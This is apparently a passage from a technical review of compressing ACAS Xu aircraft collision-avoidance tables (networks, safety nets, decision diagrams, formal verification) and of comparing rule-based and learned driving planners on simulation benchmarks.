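*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total cost of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards, *c* is the immediate cost, and *P* is the probability that the next state is *s*′. The best action is the one with the lowest *Q*. *Dynamic programming* solves the equation by working backwards from the moment of a possible collision, when the costs are known. From these it computes the costs of all states one step earlier, and it repeats this until the table is full.

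Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory a penalty of 1. In one state, the probability of a near-collision is 1% if the aircraft flies straight on and 0.1% if it climbs. The expected penalties are 100 for flying on and 10 + 1 = 11 for climbing, so the system advises the pilot to climb. If the probabilities were 0.005% and zero, the expected penalties would be 0.5 and 1, and the system would issue no advisory. The calculation treats each state separately, so the answer for a state does not depend on how often aircraft get into it, as it would with training that minimises average error.

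The answers still depend on the model of how aircraft and pilots behave. In simulations and replays of recorded encounters, an early ACAS X cut collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. But it gave aircraft using closely spaced parallel runways 2,783 more advisories than TCAS did, an increase of over a third. The designers had not modelled parallel approaches, and this omission had much the same effect as a missing rule.

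The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, is now in service. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the US Federal Aviation Administration has accepted it, it was approved for European airspace in March 2025, and it is replacing TCAS II as airlines renew their equipment.

An ACAS X table counts as a rule-based method here because anyone can look up the decision for a given state. The table is an exact specification, but no person wrote its conditions. An engineer can see that the advisory for some state is a strong left turn, but cannot point to a rule that explains why.

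### Too large for the aircraft

Most work on compression concerns ACAS Xu, the version for drones, particularly its advice on turns. Seven quantities define a state: the distance to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), its bearing, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Of the five advisories, "clear of conflict" means no manoeuvre is needed, and the other four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

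The number of states grows quickly because it is the product of the number of values for each of the seven quantities. The full output of dynamic programming takes up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* by Julian, Lopez and colleagues. Removing states in regions where the scores vary smoothly made the table 180 times smaller, leaving 120 million states with five scores each. At four bytes per score, that is still 2.4 GB. The latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* by Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026).

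Julian and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the scores in 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size. When they minimised the ordinary squared error, the network matched the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. The best and second-best advisories often have similar scores, so a small error can change which ranks first. The team then increased the penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse than it was or any other look better, since those can change the ranking. This raised agreement on turns to 90–94% without using more memory.

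A later design uses 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Each has six hidden layers of 50 units. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a method for proving properties of these networks, gives their total size as under 3 MB.

### Where the networks depart from the table

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory, with the tables. It measured agreement separately for states where the table's answer is "clear of conflict" and states where it is a turn.

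| Network | Agreement on clear states | Agreement on states that need a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

A single average would conceal most of this difference. If 90% of states were clear, the first network's overall agreement would be 0.9 × 97.76% + 0.1 × 57.44%, or about 93.7%. The 10% of states that need a turn would account for about two-thirds of the disagreements. If 99% of states were clear, the average would rise to about 97.4% with no change to the network.

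The figures for turns probably make the networks look more dangerous than they are, because a weak left turn in place of a strong left turn counts as a disagreement, just as a right turn would. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the networks were fitted to an earlier version of the tables. The networks cover nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, whereas the tables that Boniol and colleagues used have ten. This difference could partly explain why Julian and colleagues' network did so much better on turns when they tested it against its own table.

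The network's departures from the table can improve safety. Julian and colleagues simulated 1.5 million encounters, weighted by how likely each was. The chance of a near mid-air collision was 0.0155% with the table and 0.0127% with the network, which also gave slightly fewer alerts. The table's advice changes in jumps because each state has its own entry, while the network's output varies smoothly between states. In one encounter, the network's advice to turn left came a little earlier than the table's, and the aircraft passed safely. With the table, the aircraft turned too late, changed direction and came too close. The team warns that most of its encounters were near misses and that earlier alerts could mean more unnecessary ones in ordinary traffic.

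### What proofs can establish about the networks

Simulations test only a sample of the possible encounters, while *Reluplex* presents a method for proving that a network has a given property for every input in some range. Each unit in these networks computes *x*, a weighted sum of its inputs, and outputs max(0, *x*), so it is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output of *x*. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can check whether any input breaks the property. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, far too many to check one by one.

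*Reluplex* starts from a standard linear solver, lets the inputs and outputs of units be temporarily inconsistent, and then repairs them one by one. It splits the problem into two cases, with a unit on in one and off in the other, only after it has repaired that unit five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine all the others. The search may find a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the property. If it instead rules out every case, the property holds, apart from a small risk of rounding errors in the solver. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, the type common in image recognition.

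*Reluplex* reports checks of ten properties. Two of these, covering different situations, require that a network never give "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Both held on all 42 networks tested. Another requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring choice when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the paper describes this as acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. Six properties concerned only one network each. Four held, one failed, and one was undecided when time ran out.

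All ten properties are about single decisions, but a collision depends on a series of decisions and on how the aircraft respond. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied whole encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favor the networks. Their search starts from all possible near-collisions and works backwards one second at a time to find which earlier states and advisories could have led there. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid to keep the number of cases finite, then replayed any failure on the original networks without rounding.

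The search usually found a genuine failure in under a minute. In one case, an intruder was approaching from behind and the drone was already moving out of the way when the network issued a command to turn back into the intruder's path. A standard measure of collision avoidance compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system, so a system can score well and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

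Random testing would rarely have found these failures. When Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random simulations, each batch averaged about 17 near-collisions with both aircraft at the same altitude. When the aircraft were still converging vertically, the average was 0.07, or about one near-collision in 21 million simulations. Even in 100 such batches, no failure occurred at speeds as extreme as some that the backward search found. Bak and Tran also used the backward search to prove that drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second would have no near-collisions, but the proof holds only for the version with rounded inputs.

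Some of these failures may not be due to compression. In one, the intruder was much faster than the drone, and the drone turned too late because the system ignores aircraft more than 60,760 feet away. The table probably has the same limit. Another failure seems to come from the network. Its advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn as the intruder's bearing passed directly behind the drone, where the angle jumps from −180° to 180°. Bearings on either side of that jump are almost the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input scale. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump caused many of the errors in the networks they trained, and suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine.

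### Storing the exceptions

If a network is wrong on a known set of states, designers can store the right answers for just those states. This hybrid, which the literature calls a *safety net*, first appeared in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. In the version that Christensen and colleagues built, it works as follows:

1. Engineers train the networks on the full table.
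2. They run the networks on every state in the table and compare the advisories.
3. Wherever a network is wrong, they store the state and the correct advisory in a small table of exceptions.
4. In flight, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest state in the original table and looks for it among the exceptions.
5. If the state is there, the system gives the stored advisory. Otherwise it runs the network.

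The combined system matches the original table on every state in it, because for each state the engineers have either checked that the network is right or stored the table's answer as an exception. A poor network needs more exceptions, which makes the system larger, but it still matches the table. The engineers can also train and test on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake, because the network will never receive a state outside the table and so doesn't need to generalise.

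Christensen and colleagues looked for the network design that would give the smallest total. They used two simplified open-source systems based on early prototypes of ACAS X. HCAS advises turns and assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. VCAS advises climbs and descents. The team varied the number of layers, their width and the function each unit computes, and trained every combination five times. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units did best. Training the networks only on which advisory was best, ignoring the scores, also helped. For VCAS, this cut the number of exceptions at least tenfold, particularly in smaller networks.

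| System | States the networks get right | Total memory | Memory for networks | Memory for exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| VCAS | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both would fit in 512 MB, and both return a result within about 50 microseconds on an ordinary processor, well under the one second between updates. The VCAS networks fail on only about 2% of states, but these exceptions take up more than 99% of the memory.

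Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with at least 4 GiB for the ACAS Xu table, but the simplified systems cover far fewer states, about 2.2 million for HCAS (40 networks with 53,792 states each) and 36 million for VCAS. At one byte per advisory, a plain list of advisories would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, which is less than either safety net. A more compact format for the exceptions would reduce the VCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB. The case for safety nets is stronger at full scale, where each ACAS Xu network would have to cover about 1.2 billion states and even the plain list would be too large. The team presents its results as a demonstration of the method and expects a full-scale safety net to be considerably larger.

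The guarantee also applies only at the *grid points*, the exact combinations of values that the table lists. A real aircraft is almost always between them. Rounding ensures the system gives the table's advisory for the nearest grid point, but that advisory may not be best for the aircraft's actual position.

ACAS Xa fills the gaps between grid points by interpolation, which blends the scores of the surrounding points. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) point out in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that this can produce an advisory that is not the best at any of those points. Suppose that at one grid point a left turn scores 0, a right turn 10 and flying straight on 4, where lower is better, while at the next point the left turn scores 10, the right turn 0 and flying straight on 4. Halfway between them, either turn scores 5 and flying straight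 on still scores 4. The system would then tell the pilot to fly straight on, although a turn is best at both grid points.

To get a guarantee over whole regions, *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* divided the space of states into boxes with grid points at the corners. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, software then tried to prove for each box that the network's possible advisories anywhere inside were consistent with the table's. A fast, approximate tool settled many of the boxes, and *Reluplex* and a similar solver worked on the rest. Any box without a proof was added to the exceptions. This method covers the states between grid points but takes far more computation. Even with both speeds fixed and the aircraft assumed to be at the same altitude, there were 304,000 boxes.

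### An exact alternative

Boniol and colleagues used *binary decision diagrams* instead of neural networks. These diagrams represent a function as a series of yes-or-no tests and store any repeated part only once. For example, a rule might apply when *y* is true and at least one of *x* and *z* is also true. A diagram that tests *y* first can stop if *y* is false. Otherwise it tests *x*, and then *z* only if *x* is false, so it contains three tests. A diagram that tests *x* first, then *y*, then *z* needs four, because it must include the test of *y* twice. Both diagrams give the right answer for every input. For a given order of tests, there is only one smallest diagram.

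An ACAS Xu table for one previous advisory has almost 90 million states. Boniol and colleagues wrote each state as 30 binary digits and built a diagram that tests those digits. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so much of the diagram repeats and can be merged. To increase the repetition, they numbered the values so that neighbouring values differ in only one digit. They also used software to search for a good order of tests, which reduced one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. They then turned the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and checked the code against every entry in the tables.

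| Form | Memory for one previous advisory | Average time on a desktop computer | Same advisory as the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | 123 microseconds | – |
| Networks | about 0.5 MB | 1.6 microseconds | Not always |
| Networks with safety net | at least 65 MB | not measured | Yes |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | 0.45 microseconds | Yes |

The original table also stores scores, which the diagrams leave out, so Boniol and colleagues estimate that about 94 MB is a fairer size to compare against. The diagrams are still more than 30 times smaller. The 65 MB for a safety net comes from earlier work that held one of the table's quantities fixed, so the true size may be higher.

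The diagrams had a larger speed advantage on small onboard computers. On one board, they took 7 microseconds on average, compared with 514 for the networks. But the worst time matters more than the average for software that must always respond on time, and the diagrams' slowest run on that board took almost 6 milliseconds. A version of the diagrams on a programmable chip never took more than 2.2 microseconds.

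Leaving out the scores limits the diagrams to encounters with one intruder, so even a diagram that matches the table on every state can't handle the edge case of two. When there are several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each one before choosing an advisory, which it can't do if it only has the best advisory for each. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the scores would take about 15 more binary digits and make the diagrams substantially larger. When sensor readings are uncertain, ACAS Xu also averages the scores over several possible positions of the intruder. For this reason, Julian and colleagues trained their network to reproduce the scores. Christensen and colleagues trained theirs only on the best advisory, which loses the same information.

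### Errors in the original tables

An exact copy also reproduces any mistakes in the table. Boniol and colleagues checked the properties from *Reluplex* on their diagrams. To test a property, the software searches for states that meet the property's conditions but have a forbidden advisory. If there are none, the property holds for the whole table. Otherwise the software returns an example, which the team looked up in the original table to confirm the violation.

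Four of the ten properties failed on at least one of the five tables. The property that the system should advise a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left failed on two tables, as did the property that it should never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. The other two failures are harder to interpret. *Reluplex* defines these properties in terms of the score for "clear of conflict", but the diagrams contain no scores, so the team must have tested some other version of them.

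*Reluplex* had proved the property about intruders from the left for only one network, so its result does not contradict the failures in the tables. The comparison also suggests that compression caused one failure. When vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the system should either continue that turn or give "clear of conflict". The table satisfies this property, but the network that *Reluplex* tested does not.

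Jeannin and colleagues had already found questionable advice in an earlier table for ACAS Xa. For each advisory, they derived a formula for the relative positions from which following it is certain to avoid a near-collision, and they proved the formulas correct with a theorem prover. They then compared the formulas with the table at all 648.6 billion combinations of its values. If the pilot took three seconds to respond, the table's advice was safe, or no advisory would have been, in 97.7% of these combinations. In the remaining 2.3%, about 15 billion, a safer advisory was available.

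In one example, the table's advisory was not to climb, although the pilot was about to climb safely past the intruder's altitude. Following it would have led to a near-collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that estimate. Many of the 15 billion cases are probably less serious, because the analysis assumed that the pilot would follow the same advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can correct its advisory every second. The 2.3% is also a share of table entries, not of flights.

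If the table fails a property, that does not prove the table is unsafe, since the property itself may be wrong. The property describes how an engineer expects a sensible system to behave, while the table minimises expected cost under a model. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the property or the table should define correct behaviour. Until someone decides, a network that matches the table perfectly has been shown to copy it faithfully, which is only indirect evidence that the network is safe.

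### Does compression harm rare cases?

When Hooker and colleagues pruned neural networks in 2019, overall accuracy fell only slightly, but accuracy on some classes of image fell much more. The five networks that Boniol and colleagues tested show a similar pattern, with high agreement on common states and much lower agreement on states that need a turn. But several results from aviation are evidence against a general rule that smaller models handle rare cases worse.

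The decision diagrams are hundreds of times smaller than the tables and match their advisories in every state. Julian and colleagues recovered most of the lost turn advisories by changing the training objective. Christensen and colleagues found that widening layers beyond 50 to 100 units barely reduced the typical number of exceptions, so a much smaller network could do about as well as a large one. Their HCAS networks each have about 21,000 parameters, fewer than half the number of states they cover, and get 99.65% of states right.

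The number of changed decisions is also a poor guide to the harm done. Julian and colleagues tested a second method of compression, which merges similar parts of the table. At its loosest setting, it changed the best advisory in 11.6% of states, compared with 2.1% for the network. The simulated risk of a near-collision remained 0.0155% after rounding. Compression mainly made the system more disruptive, raising the share of encounters with an alert from 55% to 63% and increasing reversals of advice by more than half.

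All these methods save space because neighbouring states tend to have the same advisory. The hardest states to compress are those whose advisory differs from their neighbours', such as states near the boundary between a left and a right turn. These are not necessarily the rarest states. A decision diagram grows when it has to represent such a state, while a network of fixed size may get it wrong. Engineers working on ACAS Xu can find all of these errors by checking the network against every entry in the table. Nobody has a table of correct answers for every possible photograph or sentence, so developers who prune an image classifier or a language model cannot list all its errors and have to compare its accuracy on subgroups before and after pruning.

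## Rule-based and learned driving planners in rare traffic scenes

Driving software has no equivalent of the ACAS Xu table, so developers have to rely on tests. Whether rules or learned models perform better depends heavily on the test.

A *planner* is the part of the software that decides where the car should go over the next few seconds. *Perception* software turns camera images or laser scans into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The planner combines that list with the route, and usually a map, to produce a *trajectory*, a series of positions at set times. A controller turns the trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking, and the planner starts again a fraction of a second later. Most learned planners imitate recorded human driving, almost all of it in ordinary traffic. Rule-based planners follow rules such as keeping a set distance from the vehicle ahead.

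### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an *open-loop* test, the planner proposes a path at each moment of a recorded drive, and the tester measures how far each proposal is from the path the human driver took. The proposals don't change the recorded car's movements. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator carries out the proposals, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. The other road users can be *non-reactive*, meaning they repeat their recorded movements, or *reactive*, meaning the vehicles among them adjust to the car under test.

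Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran both kinds of test on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Planners receive the true positions of all objects and a detailed map, so the tests leave out perception errors. The closed-loop score for each 15-second scene is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, comfort and respect for the speed limit, multiplied by penalties. A crash that is the car's fault usually reduces the scene's score to zero. The test set, Val14, contains 1,118 scenes of 14 common types. All scores run from 0 to 100.

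| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop, non-reactive | Closed-loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open, a small network built as a baseline, was the best planner in the open-loop test but one of the worst at driving. It receives only the centreline of the route and the car's own recent motion, so it ignores all other traffic, yet it predicts human paths better than much more elaborate models. In the open-loop test, every prediction starts from where the human driver actually was, so errors never build up. In the closed-loop test, each prediction starts from wherever the last one left the car, and in one example the car gradually drifts off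 the road. Rule-based planners can lose most of their open-loop score while driving safely, because they may choose a different lane from the human driver.

### How PDM-Closed chooses a trajectory

PDM-Closed extends the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 for following another vehicle:

$$\text{acceleration} = a \times \bigl(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\bigr)$$

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead, *s*\* the safety margin and *a* the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ sets how sharply the car eases off near its target speed. Suppose δ is 4 and the car is at half its target speed. If the gap is twice the safety margin, the bracket is 1 − 0.06 − 0.25, so the car accelerates at 69% of the maximum. If the gap shrinks to half the margin, the last term becomes 4 and the car brakes hard.

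A single target speed made the car either too aggressive or too slow, depending on the scene. PDM-Closed therefore tries several:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and takes their centreline.
2. It predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction.
3. It generates 15 candidate trajectories from the formula, using five target speeds (20% to 100% of the speed limit) and three positions (on the centreline and one metre to either side).
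4. It simulates each candidate over four seconds, including how the controller would follow it.
5. It scores the results for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best.
6. If even the best candidate would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard instead.

Removing the predictions lowers the reactive score the most, from 92 to 86, compared with 88 without the range of speeds and 89 without the sideways shifts. All 15 candidates follow the same lane, so the planner cannot change lanes. Dauner and colleagues explain that attempted lane changes often ended in a collision halfway between lanes, which nuPlan penalises heavily.

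### The 2023 result and its critics

The organisers of the 2023 nuPlan challenge ranked entries by the average of the open-loop score and the two closed-loop scores, so PDM-Closed's open-loop score of 42 would have lowered its average. The team instead entered a hybrid in which a learned model adjusted only the positions more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller never uses those positions, so the car drove exactly as before while the open-loop score doubled. The hybrid came first of 25 teams with an average of 90, and the runner-up averaged 87. The other leading entries also combined learned predictions with rules that corrected them, so the clearest evidence for rules is the closed-loop comparison in the table, where even the plain driver model beat every learned planner.

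One criticism of the result is that PDM-Closed uses knowledge of how the test is scored. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that its scoring function "closely resembles the nuPlan evaluation metrics". In effect, the planner estimates the benchmark score of each candidate and follows the one with the highest estimate. *MDG*, a 2025 paper on a learned traffic model, marks PDM-Closed in its results as a method that incorporates prior knowledge or rules about scoring.

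This knowledge probably accounts for only a small part of the lead. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested rule-based planners that score trajectories with their own cost functions. The best reached 90.0 on Val14 with non-reactive traffic, compared with 92.8 for PDM-Closed. However, Look tuned the weights in those functions against nuPlan's official score on 84 training scenes, so that score had some influence on these planners too.

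The simulated traffic may also have helped PDM-Closed. In reactive tests, the other vehicles use the Intelligent Driver Model, so they behave much like it. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with a learned traffic model that interacts more realistically, and the rule-based planners and a hybrid planner scored lower.

Rule-based planners no longer lead on ordinary scenes. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists a reactive Val14 score of 93.8 for GIGAFLOW, a planner trained by trial and error in simulation, and 92.1 for the rule-based PDM-Closed.

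### Eighty constructed scenes

A score of 92 on common scenes is little evidence of how a planner will handle rare ones. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) first looked for rare scenes in the recordings by running PDM-Closed on Val14 and examining the 51 scenes in which it scored below 60. In 13 of them, the simulation had started the car off the road or too close to an obstacle, and in seven an object had suddenly appeared in front of the car. In another eight, the simulated traffic did something unrealistically dangerous, such as running a red light.

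Ten more scenes were collisions caused largely by the simulator. In six, pedestrians repeated their recorded steps regardless of the car, and in four, merging vehicles could not react to a car in the next lane. The last 13 were basic failures, such as getting stuck at a stop line. None of the 51 required the car to negotiate a lane change. This resembles the base-rate problem with fraud alarms, because difficult scenes are so rare in ordinary recordings, and PDM-Closed does so well on the rest, that simulator faults account for most of the low scores.

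The team therefore built a test, interPlan, by adding obstacles, pedestrians and traffic to nuPlan scenes or changing the destination. It has 80 scenes, ten of each of eight types: construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, parked vehicles to edge around, parked vehicles to overtake through the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero. In lane-change scenes, the score also includes the share of necessary lane changes the car completed. As with other constructed tests, the mix of scenes does not reflect how often each type occurs on real roads.

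| Planner | Type | Val14 | interPlan | Reached goal lane | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 | 0% | 100% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 77 | 31 | 0% | 100% |
| The same with lane-change rules | Rules | 75 | 31 | 52% | 80% |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 | 33% | 93% |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 | 40% | 43% |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 | 30% | 87% |
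| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 10 | 17% | 67% |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 | 30% | 47% |

The last two columns cover only the 30 lane-change scenes. PDM-Closed came first overall but never reached the goal lane. It scored 62 in these scenes for staying in its lane safely and comfortably, its default behaviour. Every learned planner reached the goal lane in some scenes but lost more points through collisions, leaving the road or stopping. The rules for changing lanes succeeded most often but still led to collisions in a fifth of the scenes, partly because they were based on the wrong assumption that vehicles approaching from behind would brake. Some of PDM-Closed's perfect safety record therefore comes from never attempting to change lanes.

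PDM-Closed scored zero at accident sites, where it stopped behind the crashed vehicles. It overtook a parked vehicle in only one of ten scenes, the one with no oncoming traffic. In scenes with jaywalkers, it scored 48, against 66 for the simpler driver model it is built on. Hallgarten and colleagues attribute part of the difference to PDM-Closed checking only two seconds ahead when it compares speeds. In two scenes, a collision was unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within those two seconds. In another, PDM-Closed swerved around the pedestrians at high speed, while the simpler model stopped to let them cross.

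### Adding the missing manoeuvres

If a rule-based planner fails mainly because it has no rule for changing lanes, engineers can add one. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) did this in *RAD-LAD* by extending PDM-Closed into a planner called RAD. PDM-Closed fixes its possible paths at the start of a scene, while RAD searches for new ones at every step. RAD adds candidate paths along neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones, and favours trajectories that end closer to the destination. When something blocks the road, RAD reduces the penalties for driving on the wrong side or outside the marked area.

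RAD scored 72 on interPlan, against 42 for PDM-Closed, and also did slightly better on ordinary scenes (92.3 against 92.1 on Val14). It uses explicit scoring to choose among its candidates, but it isn't built entirely from handwritten rules, because some of those candidates are typical manoeuvres that software extracted from recorded human driving.

The team concludes that many scenes labelled hard only show what PDM-Closed cannot do. Results on another test, Test14-hard, support this. Its creators selected scenes in which PDM-Closed did badly, so "hard" there partly means hard for PDM-Closed. With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scores 75.2 and RAD scores 80.5. One of Look's planners, which combines two textbook methods, scores 79.3.

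RAD's developers also knew what to add, because interPlan had shown two years earlier where PDM-Closed failed. They checked their additions on interPlan scenes outside the benchmark set. Ripple Down Rules grow in the same way, with each failure prompting a new rule. The jump from 42 to 72 shows how much rules can improve after someone has identified the rare cases, but not how well they cope with cases that nobody foresaw.

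### Work zones from dashcam videos

Work zones are a harder test of generalisation, because each one has its own layout of cones, barriers and temporary signs. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs work zones from dashcam videos filmed in 17 American cities. It recovers the car's path and surrounding objects from each video, using street-level photographs of the same place to fix the scale and position. It then replays the human driver's path in nuPlan, which scores it. The drivers had no accidents, so a low score suggests an error in the reconstruction or the map. Of 4,244 scenes, 2,201 scored above 90 and went into the test.

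None of the planners had trained on these scenes. The table gives results with non-reactive traffic.

| Planner | Type | Score | Scenes with a collision | Scenes where the car left the permitted lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3% | 18.0% |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8% | 30.9% |
| Pluto | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5% | 23.4% |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 53.0 | 2.2% | 27.3% |
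| Pluto with rule-based safety checks | Hybrid | 57.5 | 4.7% | 17.8% |

The rule-based planner beat the learned ones by 20 to 35 points, and the hybrid scored slightly higher than the rule-based planner. Of the learned planners, PlanTF barely moved, while Diffusion Planner drove aggressively and crashed in half the scenes.

All the planners, including the hybrid, had trouble with the lane changes that the cones required. For the last column, Ghosh and colleagues counted only lanes along the human driver's route as permitted. PDM-Closed left these lanes in 27% of scenes, more often than two of the three learned planners. When the team allowed every lane on the map, the rate fell to 9%. In many scenes, therefore, PDM-Closed failed because it followed the centreline of an ordinary lane, which is useful in normal traffic, when the cones directed traffic elsewhere.

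Removing all moving traffic from the scenes raised PDM-Closed's score only from 53.0 to 56.4, so the layout was the main difficulty. Training on work zones helped PlanTF, but even with data from all 17 cities it only matched Diffusion Planner, which had no such training, and both scored less than half as high as PDM-Closed. The test did not include RAD, whose lane changes might have helped.

The filter probably removed some of the most unusual scenes along with the faulty reconstructions. nuPlan penalises hard braking and sharp steering, so a correct reconstruction of a driver who had to do either can score below 90. The team allowed every mapped lane during this check so that legitimate detours would not lower a scene's score.

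### Separating planning errors from perception errors

All the results so far assume perfect perception. Many newer systems are *end-to-end models*, which take in camera images and produce a trajectory. When such a model crashes, it may have failed to detect the other vehicle, or it may have detected it and planned badly. Look ran UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model, in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images from recorded drives and inserts extra cars. UniAD crashed in two-thirds of the scenarios.

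Look replaced only UniAD's learned planner. The replacements received the objects UniAD detected, its forecasts of how they would move and its estimate of where the road was, but no detailed map. Each of the sixteen replacements combined one of four ways of finding a path with one of four ways of deciding how to drive along it. Look tuned them on other data and used the same settings on HUGSIM.

Nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and seven scored lower. Six of the gains and two of the losses were larger than two standard errors. The best planner raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. It searches for a path that the car can physically follow around stationary obstacles, then adjusts steering and speed to balance comfort, progress and distance from other vehicles. Picking the best of sixteen results will somewhat overstate the gain, but this gain was about seven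 times its standard error, and another planner with the same second stage gained 9.0 points.

| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 26.6 | 45.4 | +18.8 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 | +17.8 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 | +15.1 |
| Driving in the same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 | +10.8 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 | +8.1 |
| Steering at the vehicle | 13.9 | 12.9 | −1.0 |

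Because both planners had the same information and used the same controller, any difference between them comes from planning. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route, so the perception had been good enough and the learned planner was at fault. In another 20, the textbook planner hit no car but did not complete the route. Both planners hit a car in the remaining 131 runs, and it is unclear why. The perception may have missed something, or both planners may have handled correct information badly. Running the textbook planner with the true positions of all objects would help to distinguish these explanations, but Look did not do this.

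The textbook planner's slower start does not seem to explain its advantage. The gain was 14.6 points in scenarios where its speed was similar to that of UniAD's planner, but only 4.0 where it was much slower. HUGSIM may favour it for another reason, since the benchmark does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane.

The textbook planner loses its advantage when another car steers at the vehicle. Its rules rely on UniAD's learned forecasts, which do not anticipate the turn, so they check for collisions against a path the other car will not take. UniAD's own planner sometimes avoids a collision because it drives faster and has already passed. The textbook planner also leaves the route more often in turns, where UniAD's learned estimate of the road tends to miss the branch the planner needs.

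Some learned systems do better than this combination of learned perception and textbook planning. WA-JEPA, a newer end-to-end model, scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios. In the hardest quarter of the test, where most of the inserted cars steer at the vehicle, it scored 13.6, compared with 13.0 for the textbook planner.

### Choosing between rules and a learned planner

Since rules and learned planners fail in different scenes, several teams have built hybrids that choose between them at each step. SAH-Drive, by Fan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SAH-Drive*, combines PDM-Closed with a diffusion model, which generates varied trajectories by gradually removing noise from random ones. An explicit score, much like PDM-Closed's own, rates the best candidate from each planner as excellent, ordinary or poor. The system then chooses as follows:

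- If only one candidate is poor, the system uses the other.
- If both are poor, it uses the learned planner, which is more likely to find a way out.
- If neither is poor, it favours the planner with the better recent record.
- If PDM-Closed stays excellent for several steps in a row, it takes over again.

When the system chooses the learned planner, it blends that planner's trajectory with the best one from PDM-Closed, giving more weight to whichever scores higher. The learned planner was in control 6.7% of the time in one ordinary scene and 43.3% of the time in one overtaking scene.

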